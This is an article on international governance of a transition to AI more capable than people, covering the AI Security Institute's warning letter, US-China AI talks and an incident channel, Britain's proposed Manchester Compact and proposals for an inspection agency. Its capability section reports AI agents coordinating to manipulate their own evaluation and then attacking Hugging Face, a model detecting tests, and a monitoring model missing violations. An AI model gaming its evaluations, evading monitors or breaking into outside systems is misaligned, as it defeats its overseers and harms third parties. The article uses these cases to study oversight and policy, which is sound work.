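# Global governance of the transition to AI more capable than people: institutions, enforcement and rule-breaking actors

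## What governments would have to coordinate if AI becomes more capable than people

Global governance of AI is the agreements, institutions and working practices through which states jointly manage a technology that none of them can manage alone. Governments already cooperate in similar ways on nuclear material, civil aviation and the ozone layer. The hardest case for AI is a transition in which AI systems match and then surpass people at intellectual work. States would have to agree on what anyone may build, who checks compliance, and who shares in the gains, possibly in very little time.

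Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all kinds of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than people at all cognitive work. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so in an American document the phrase may refer to an ordinary chatbot. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, Britain's state testing body for advanced AI, describes it as a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, and the research can produce more capable AI. AI R&D automation is a milder condition in which people hand over a growing part of the research but still direct it.

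Many proposed rules apply to compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. It comes mainly from specialised chips, which are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship and power. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Chip capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 processor. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 of the low-precision operations common in AI training each second, so 10,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of that peak would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because one measure can be converted into the other in this way, a rule can set its limit on either the training run or the hardware. Neither limit does much to control an open-weight model once it has been released, because the developer has published its trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can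 run or alter it.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

The most capable AI systems now work as agents. A person sets a task, and the system writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, for hours or days. The three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned. By September, OpenAI was reporting that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI. OpenAI's chief scientist is one of the paper's many co-authors. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the systems automate only part of the work, and this is not yet recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers are also aiming for AI that improves itself. In September, thirty-five of them outlined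 five levels of it, as reported in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 29 November 2026 the two directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about where AI is heading. They published the letter the next day at his request. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", a line that Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They concluded that,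 on the present course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain about this.

Most of the figures on automation come from the developers. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), sets them out:

- OpenAI reports that its average researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents complete almost half of the research tasks that last several hours without human help.
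- Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development while people only supervise. In February the share was below 1%.
- METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates from internal company data that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

Six days of agent work is worth less than six days of a researcher's work, since agents still fail or need help on more than half of the longer tasks. Anthropic's 26% is the company's own count, and GovAI dates it to August, so it was at least three months old when the directors wrote. METR's estimate matters more for governments because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the amount of effort. Taken at face value, it means a year of progress at the old rate now takes six months. That is a large change, but well short of what GovAI means by an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress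 happen in months or less. The institute's Technical primer says that progress could also slow down.

The evidence on the limits of oversight is more direct. According to ai-monitor, some 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 of their logs, and people read about 50 of those. Good behaviour in a test is also poor evidence about a system that can tell tests from real use. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. Developers also cannot rely solely on another AI system to do the checking. When testers used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor a second model, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the second model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses.

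A failure has also occurred outside the laboratory. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

### Why one country's rules are not enough

Burnham concluded from the letter that countries need to act together on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. If Britain legislated alone, most of the problem would remain, for three reasons.

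One reason to coordinate is that harm crosses borders. In the week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Investigations were continuing, but the Prime Minister's Office took the speed and nature of the attack as a sign that the attackers had used AI tools. British law can bind a developer in Britain, but it can do little about an attacker abroad who uses a model trained in a third country. If the model is open-weight, no developer could switch it off. The same goes for the graver dangers on GovAI's list, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or a superintelligent system that escapes human control.

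Restraint also puts whoever exercises it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive have signed an open letter asking for the means to pace AI development, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They have more power than almost anyone to slow their own companies down, so their request for shared tools suggests they expect a company that slows alone to lose ground without making the world much safer. States face the same difficulty on a larger scale. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke conflict.

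Governments would also have to settle who makes the decisions. Britain has a capable testing institute, but the companies choose what it may test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute would not get access to new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute had results on GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so OpenAI evidently did not withhold everything. When Burnham wanted to know how worried to be, he called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most governments have no testing institute and could not count on getting such a call answered. Their citizens still bear the risks, while the profits and decisions stay in a few countries.

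A powerful country can sometimes influence how AI is governed abroad without other countries' agreement. The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, gives two examples: export controls on chips, which work because the supply chain has chokepoints, and the "Brussels Effect", by which one jurisdiction's regulations spill over into others. Both last only as long as other countries need the chips or the market. Neither lets other countries constrain the country that applies it, so denying chips to a rival does nothing to reassure that rival about the denying country's own laboratories.

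### Six tasks, and the institutions that might do them

Six tasks remain for states to do together: establishing shared facts, setting common rules, checking that others keep them, responding to violations, communicating in a crisis, and dividing benefits and authority.

Governments would need to agree on the facts early, because states that disagree about how far AI has advanced will not agree on where to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, launched its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* to address the lack of shared facts. Its staff see broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. Common rules would turn such signals into limits, such as a ceiling on how fast capabilities may grow, and would have to cover what developers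 do before they sell anything. ai-monitor objects that European and international regulation takes effect when a product reaches the market, after developers have already spent months using their strongest models internally to build the next ones.

Verification, which means checking that other parties keep an agreement, is hard because the activity that matters happens inside private data centres. GovAI recommends that auditors work inside the companies and that governments develop verification tools before they need them for an agreement. The response to a detected violation may range from a trade barrier to force, and states would do well to agree beforehand on who decides it.

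Crisis communication is a separate task because some of the worst crises may occur without any government breaking the rules. If the July agents had broken into a rival state's ministry, that state would have seen an attack from American computers, and OpenAI would not have known enough to explain it. The last task is dividing benefits and authority, which affects whether countries without leading developers have any reason to accept the other arrangements.

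*International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The table lists each model, the task it serves, and a roughly similar existing body from another field.

| Model | Existing body of this kind | Task it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Shared facts |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G20 | Common rules, at the stage of agreeing on aims |
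| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Common rules in detail; some checking, through certification |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | Checking; part of the response to violations |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Crisis communication |
| International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Dividing authority over what gets built, and the results |
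| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Dividing benefits |

The match is inexact in places. The enforcement mechanisms the reviewers list include bans, export-control lists, licences, inspections and registers of key materials. These prevent or detect violations, but none penalises a state that has already broken the rules. Some individual proposals go further. One would shut uncertified countries out of trade, and another would, in extreme cases, rely on the UN Security Council's power to authorise force. Authority also has no model of its own, but comes up in every model as a question of voting rules and who sits on the board.

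Even the least demanding models take time. Roberts, one of the critics in the review, points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the climate panel, which can seem an easy precedent for AI. Forums with wide membership tend to be slow and to settle for whatever the most reluctant member accepts. Small clubs move faster but leave out states, above all China, whose absence may make the effort fail. Encouragingly, von Ingersleben, also in the review, notes that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, even though their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. This suggests that shared facts and technical rules may be easier to agree on than anything that affects power.

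### The rule-breaker

All of these arrangements are vulnerable to rule-breakers, meaning states, companies, groups or AI systems that do what an agreement forbids while others keep to it. The others' compliance can be what makes breaking the rule worthwhile.

Suppose two states with equally good AI agree to stop improving it for a year, but one continues in a hidden data centre at the pace METR estimates, which is twice the old rate. If the other state finds out after one month, it is behind by two months of progress at the old rate and can probably catch up. If it finds out after ten months, it is twenty months behind, and the cheat may by then have systems that speed up its research further.

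There are four main views of what states should do. Supporters of voluntary cooperation between sovereign states would start with openness and common standards, which governments might accept soon. Others think that promises need the backing of an institution, and propose an international inspection agency or a joint development project that several states would own and govern. Supporters of a halt agreement would stop development beyond a set level until the parties have met agreed conditions, because they doubt that anyone could control AI beyond that level. Those who rely on deterrence and national advantage expect rivals to cheat on shared rules, so they would have their own country stay ahead or threaten anyone who tries to pull ahead. Much of the disagreement is about how much a rule-breaker gains while others comply, whether the others can detect the violation in time, and whether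 they can then punish or reverse it. People also disagree about who besides states can break the rules, and what terms are fair enough for countries to join an agreement and stay in it.

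## The case for voluntary cooperation between sovereign states

Supporters of voluntary cooperation would start by having governments talk regularly, warn each other of serious incidents, and agree on how to test AI systems. States could do this without giving up any authority, admitting inspectors, or halting AI development. Supporters argue that these steps can begin now and that stricter rules would need them anyway, but they can still doubt that the steps would be enough for a transition to superintelligence.

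### Why rivals would talk

Some dangers from AI threaten a country whichever country leads in AI. Shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that the leading American models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Thieves can use a model from either country to break into an American bank, so America's lead does little to protect the bank if a Chinese developer is careless, and Chinese banks face the same risk from careless American developers.

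Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the United States and China only have to admit that they share some vulnerabilities to set up such a system, and need not trust each other first. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would then help each side work out the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis.

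In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, observed that the US and Chinese governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. This is a strong reason to doubt that they will slow down together, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will warn each other about incidents. Even a state trying to win the race can want to know within the hour whether the agents attacking its power grid belong to a rival's military or escaped from a company's test.

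Such a warning is useful only if officials know whom to call and can expect an answer. For this reason, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, so in that case, at least, the equipment was not the problem. Regular meetings might make officials more likely to answer, but they might make no difference if leaders refuse calls to show displeasure.

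Voluntary cooperation can also be arranged faster than a treaty. Two governments can set up a telephone line in weeks. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed, in November 2026, to start drafting rules. A treaty on advanced AI that took as long would probably arrive after the transition was over.

### A pact that does not depend on trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would go further than talks and have the United States and China agree a pact. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a state will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. She would leave out privacy, censorship and military uses of AI, because the two countries are unlikely to agree on them soon. The pact would cover only outcomes that neither government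 wants, chiefly losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the building of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm.

Wagman would have governments negotiate when to brake rather than how fast to go. They would agree beforehand on a set of warning signs, and on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs show a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it. Her examples of warning signs are:

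- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

On a plain reading, the first two signs have already appeared, at Anthropic and among OpenAI's agents in July. Governments would therefore have to define how rapid growth must be, and how much manipulation there must be, to count as a sign. The pact would change nothing at first if they set these levels above what companies already do, but lower levels would require an immediate slowdown, which would be much harder for governments to agree to.

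The pact also has to deter cheating. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and carry a large enough penalty to make compliance rational. A simple model shows how these two requirements trade off. Let *g* be what a cheat gains if nobody notices, *c* the penalty if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they catch it early enough to take the gain away. A state gains on average from cheating when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*, so compliance is the better choice when *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *c*).

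To deter cheating when the penalty equals the gain, other states need a better than even chance of catching it. If the penalty is three times the gain, a chance above one in four is enough. The main weakness of a purely voluntary arrangement is that it has no penalty, so a state has nothing to lose by cheating and can expect to gain unless detection is certain.

Wagman's focus on catastrophe helps somewhat, because a state that loses control of its own AI suffers too, which lowers *g*. But this restrains only governments that believe the danger applies to them. A government that trusts its own safeguards will consider only the gain. Talks could help even without penalties if they persuade officials on both sides that the danger is real.

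Standards can come to carry penalties even without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations against money laundering are not a treaty, but member governments review one another's compliance, and the task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky, which puts pressure on them to comply. However, the lists have mostly hurt small and middle-sized economies that need access to larger ones. A similar list probably would not restrain the United States or China, which have the most capable AI and are best able to resist outside pressure.

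### What the United States and China have agreed

The present talks go back to the Beijing summit in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The ministry gave no date, and Washington at first published no equivalent statement, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* pointed out. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already spoken of the agreement.

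The governments next discussed it on 20 September, in trade talks in Manhattan between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty, and that the Americans excluded chip export controls from the negotiations. China gave no immediate answer. It is mildly encouraging that the proposal came only twelve days after three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models in "malicious campaigns", a charge that Beijing called groundless.

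*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September session as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, says the National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side of that earlier dialogue. It judges that Washington treated the dialogue as a way to manage AI risks, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady relations. Bessent's part in the new talks gives them a senior sponsor but also ties them to trade, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

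Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and over the next two days each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted the passages on AI, which differ slightly.

| Point | White House wording | Chinese State Council wording |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
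| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI of every kind, but it could cause trouble if anyone later reads the American phrase in its older sense and concludes that the channel covers only systems far beyond today's. More importantly, both texts record an agreement to set up a channel, not that one is already working.

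Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Governments may find it easier to endorse the second aim than to test whether it has been met. Exchanging test methods is more concrete, and would give each government some basis for judging the other's claims about a model. It need not mean letting the other side run the tests.

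It is unclear whether the round of the dialogue due in November took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The report did not mention a session of the dialogue. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round, held a working meeting without publicity, or missed the date.

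The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new statement. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but requires less human control over each, since a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved". Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

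### What the alert channel still lacks

The public terms omit most of what an official would need during an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

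Some people on the Chinese side evidently saw the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that both countries planned to take up specifics in the next round. The account suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails. The account also favoured giving other countries more of a voice.

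Answering the last question, what follows a failure to report, would make the channel somewhat more of an obligation and less of a courtesy. Yuyuan Tantian also argued for reporting rules on the grounds that without reports, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. A duty officer could recognise each of these events. An AI agreement might similarly require notification when "an agent has left its test environment and entered a foreign computer network", which is much easier to apply than "a serious AI incident".

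Even a well-drafted trigger would depend on companies. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element. July's attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters, because a government cannot pass on a warning about agents if their own developer has not noticed what they are doing. If another government asked about such an attack, an innocent government could only answer "we don't know yet", and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same answer. Regular contact might help the other side judge whether to believe that answer, but requiring companies to report such incidents to their own government within hours would probably help more.

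Governments may also have reasons to keep quiet. A government that reports an escaped model reveals to its rival roughly how capable the model is and where the developer's security failed. The United States, which proposed the channel, currently has the stronger models and so has more to reveal. Harjani thought the mechanism was an easily achievable way to build confidence, but doubted whether the two governments would use it effectively.

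### The Manchester Compact and the G20

Britain's proposal has more parties in view. The Manchester Compact that Burnham hopes to agree through the G20 in 2027 would rest on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
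- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The middle two guardrails are the closest to rules. A government could turn them into a reporting deadline and a right of access for testers, which would both fill gaps in the US-China channel. The first describes a technical result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for much more capable systems, as the AI Security Institute warned in its letter. Taken literally, it would forbid building such systems until somebody can guarantee that result, and Burnham has not proposed that. The last is broad enough for almost any government to endorse.

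All four concern what developers do, and none covers how states would check on one another or respond to a state that signed and then let its companies carry on as before. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer may prove more useful than the compact's text, because a government with no testing body cannot tell whether a developer has met any standard.

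The G20 is a natural place to try this because it includes the United States, China and large countries without leading developers, such as Brazil and India. But it works by consensus, and its declarations have no legal force. G20 ministers stressed national sovereignty in a September 2026 statement. A compact that let each government apply the guardrails in its own way could fit with that, but one that gave outside experts the right to enter American or Chinese laboratories would be much harder to reconcile with it. If governments wait until late 2027 to agree on a compact, AI will have advanced in the meantime by about as much as it used to in two years, at the pace METR estimates.

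### UN bodies, company pledges and autonomous weapons

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China was willing to continue its dialogue with Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He had been asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance.

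The UN General Assembly created two bodies for voluntary cooperation on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks in a yearly report. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss the findings, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military matters. Yearly reports are also slow for a field where the share of research led by AI can grow many times over in a year, but the panel could still give governments a shared account of the basics.

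The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies to the US administration. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January. Although the accord is domestic, it matters abroad because the leading developers are American and auditors inside them could supply the facts that an incident alert needs. Those auditors would do little to reassure China. As Wagman points out about a similar proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, evaluators inside a company address the problem inside the laboratory but leave open how each rival state can know that the other is complying.

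Voluntary discussion may be far from producing a rule, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that a U.N. decision of 21 November gives experts two years to draft a text and leaves open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep to their schedule, they will finish the text 15 years after the discussions began.

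The table sets these arrangements against the coordination tasks that states face.

| Arrangement | Task it serves | What happens to a party that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Shared facts; perhaps common testing practices | The other side may stop attending; no agreed penalty |
| US-China incident channel | Crisis communication | No published consequence for a late, false or missing alert |
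| Trump-Xi understanding on military AI | Common rules, as a principle | Nothing specified, and no means of checking |
| Manchester Compact | Common rules, as aims; independent checks on developers | Still a proposal; the guardrails include no penalty |
| G20 ministerial statement | Common rules, as aims | No legal consequence |
| UN scientific panel | Shared facts | Governments may disregard its reports |
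| UN Global Dialogue | Common rules, as aims; a hearing for countries without leading developers | A state may stay away or disregard the discussion |
| White House Accord | Common rules and checking, for companies in one country | A company risks its standing with the administration |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Common rules for one military use | No rules exist yet, and they may not bind |

The arrangements barely address two of the six tasks. None provides for a joint response to a violation, and none divides benefits or authority, unless the chance to speak at the Global Dialogue counts as a share of either.

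### Whether steps that bind nobody lead to rules that do

Critics can fairly say that governments have agreed only to measures that require them to give up nothing. Trump accepted the alert channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Harjani expects the competition to change little, with companies on both sides still pressing for an advantage. Talks might even do harm if they let leaders appear to address a danger while their developers go on as before.

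The usual reply is that modest steps prepare for larger ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust, and that future meetings could address more sensitive subjects such as AI in weapons. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, counted the start of institution-building on mutual vulnerabilities among the May summit's most important and least noticed results.

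This reply has some historical support. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and exchange information on the ozone layer, without requiring specific cuts in the chemicals that were destroying it. Binding cuts followed two and a half years later in the Montreal Protocol. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their nuclear arsenals in 1972. But governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, and global emissions were still rising three decades later. The striking discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica helped the ozone negotiators, as did industry's ability to develop substitutes for the chemicals. There may be plenty of alarming discoveries about advanced AI too, but a country that gives up the most capable systems has no obvious substitute.

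Early talks can lead to binding rules, sometimes quickly, but not by themselves. They are most likely to help if they produce things that a later agreement could adopt: a shared definition of loss of control, test methods that both sides accept, a list of reportable incidents, and officials who have already worked together on a false alarm. By early December 2026, the US-China talks had publicly produced little of this, though they were only a few months old. Yuyuan Tantian reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, had suggested a way around slow national governments, in which California would try out cooperation first and build a framework for others to adopt. Several leading developers are based in California, which makes the idea more realistic, but a state cannot speak for the American military or intelligence services.

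Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce broke down and officials still responded on the AI channel, that would be better evidence of a habit of talking than friendly summits are.

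## The case for an international inspection agency or a joint project

Voluntary arrangements leave each government to judge whether the others are keeping their word. Supporters of stronger institutions would give that judgement to a permanent body with its own staff and legal powers. An inspection agency would leave AI development to companies but set standards for the largest projects, check compliance, and refuse permission to any project it considered too dangerous. A joint project would move the most advanced development from competing companies to a single effort that several governments own and govern.

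NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for both an international AGI research centre modelled on CERN and an agency to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

### Proposals for an agency since 2023

The best-known early proposal came from an AI developer, OpenAI. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime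 voluntarily, and individual countries would then write them into law. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence.

Later that year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in more detail, describing four possible bodies. The "Advanced AI Governance Organization" is the closest to an inspection agency. It would set standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. The lightest form of monitoring would rely on states to report on themselves. A stricter form would review whether governments enforce the standards at home, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety, and the strictest would send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues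 expected agreement to become harder with each step, and thought adequate monitoring between rival powers would be very difficult.

They also suggested that countries could press others to join by refusing to import AI from any country the new organisation had not certified, just as they already keep out flights from places that lack the aviation body's certification. This would put pressure on countries that want to sell AI abroad, but much less on those that build it mainly for their own army or their own large market.

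At the UN, progress has been slow. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, hoped that governments would create an AI agency around the Summit of the Future in September 2024, as TIME reported beforehand. The summit led instead to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can inspect anything. The next attempt came from the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, which convened a panel of AGI experts. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a post on the futurist David Wood's blog, quotes the panel's four recommendations, which the General Assembly would take up in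 a special session:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give governments early warning
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a framework convention with tiers of risk, whose measures would run from common standards and licensing to joint research facilities, with red lines that nobody may cross
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible

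A year later there was still no special session. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for the same council, the panel's chair, Glenn (2026), suggested that a "Committee of the Willing" might carry out the feasibility study. Glenn also relayed word from Bengio that the UN's scientific panel had no working group on AGI and that its members worried much more about present harms and inequality than about loss of control.

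Other proposals show that more ambitious institutions take longer to set up. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN treaty body that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme, and oversee deployment. Christoph expects it to reach full operation only in years four to seven, which is probably too late if AI keeps advancing at close to its present pace.

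In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, propose an agency that would do much less and could start sooner. It would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up regulators. It would not license every model, and a coalition of willing states could start it without the United States or China. Middle powers would gain from having somewhere to pool their expertise, but a coalition without either leading country would have few of the most advanced laboratories to inspect.

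OpenAI's position has moved towards American leadership. At the AI Impact Summit in 2026, Altman said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could react quickly, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported. By May the company was backing a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July Altman described an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Chesterman and Hall objected that Altman had left out the UN, the one forum where every country has a seat. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*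 (2026) called for governments and civil society to help write the standards. Access to American models is a real reward for countries that have no developer of their own, but China has less need of it because it has strong models.

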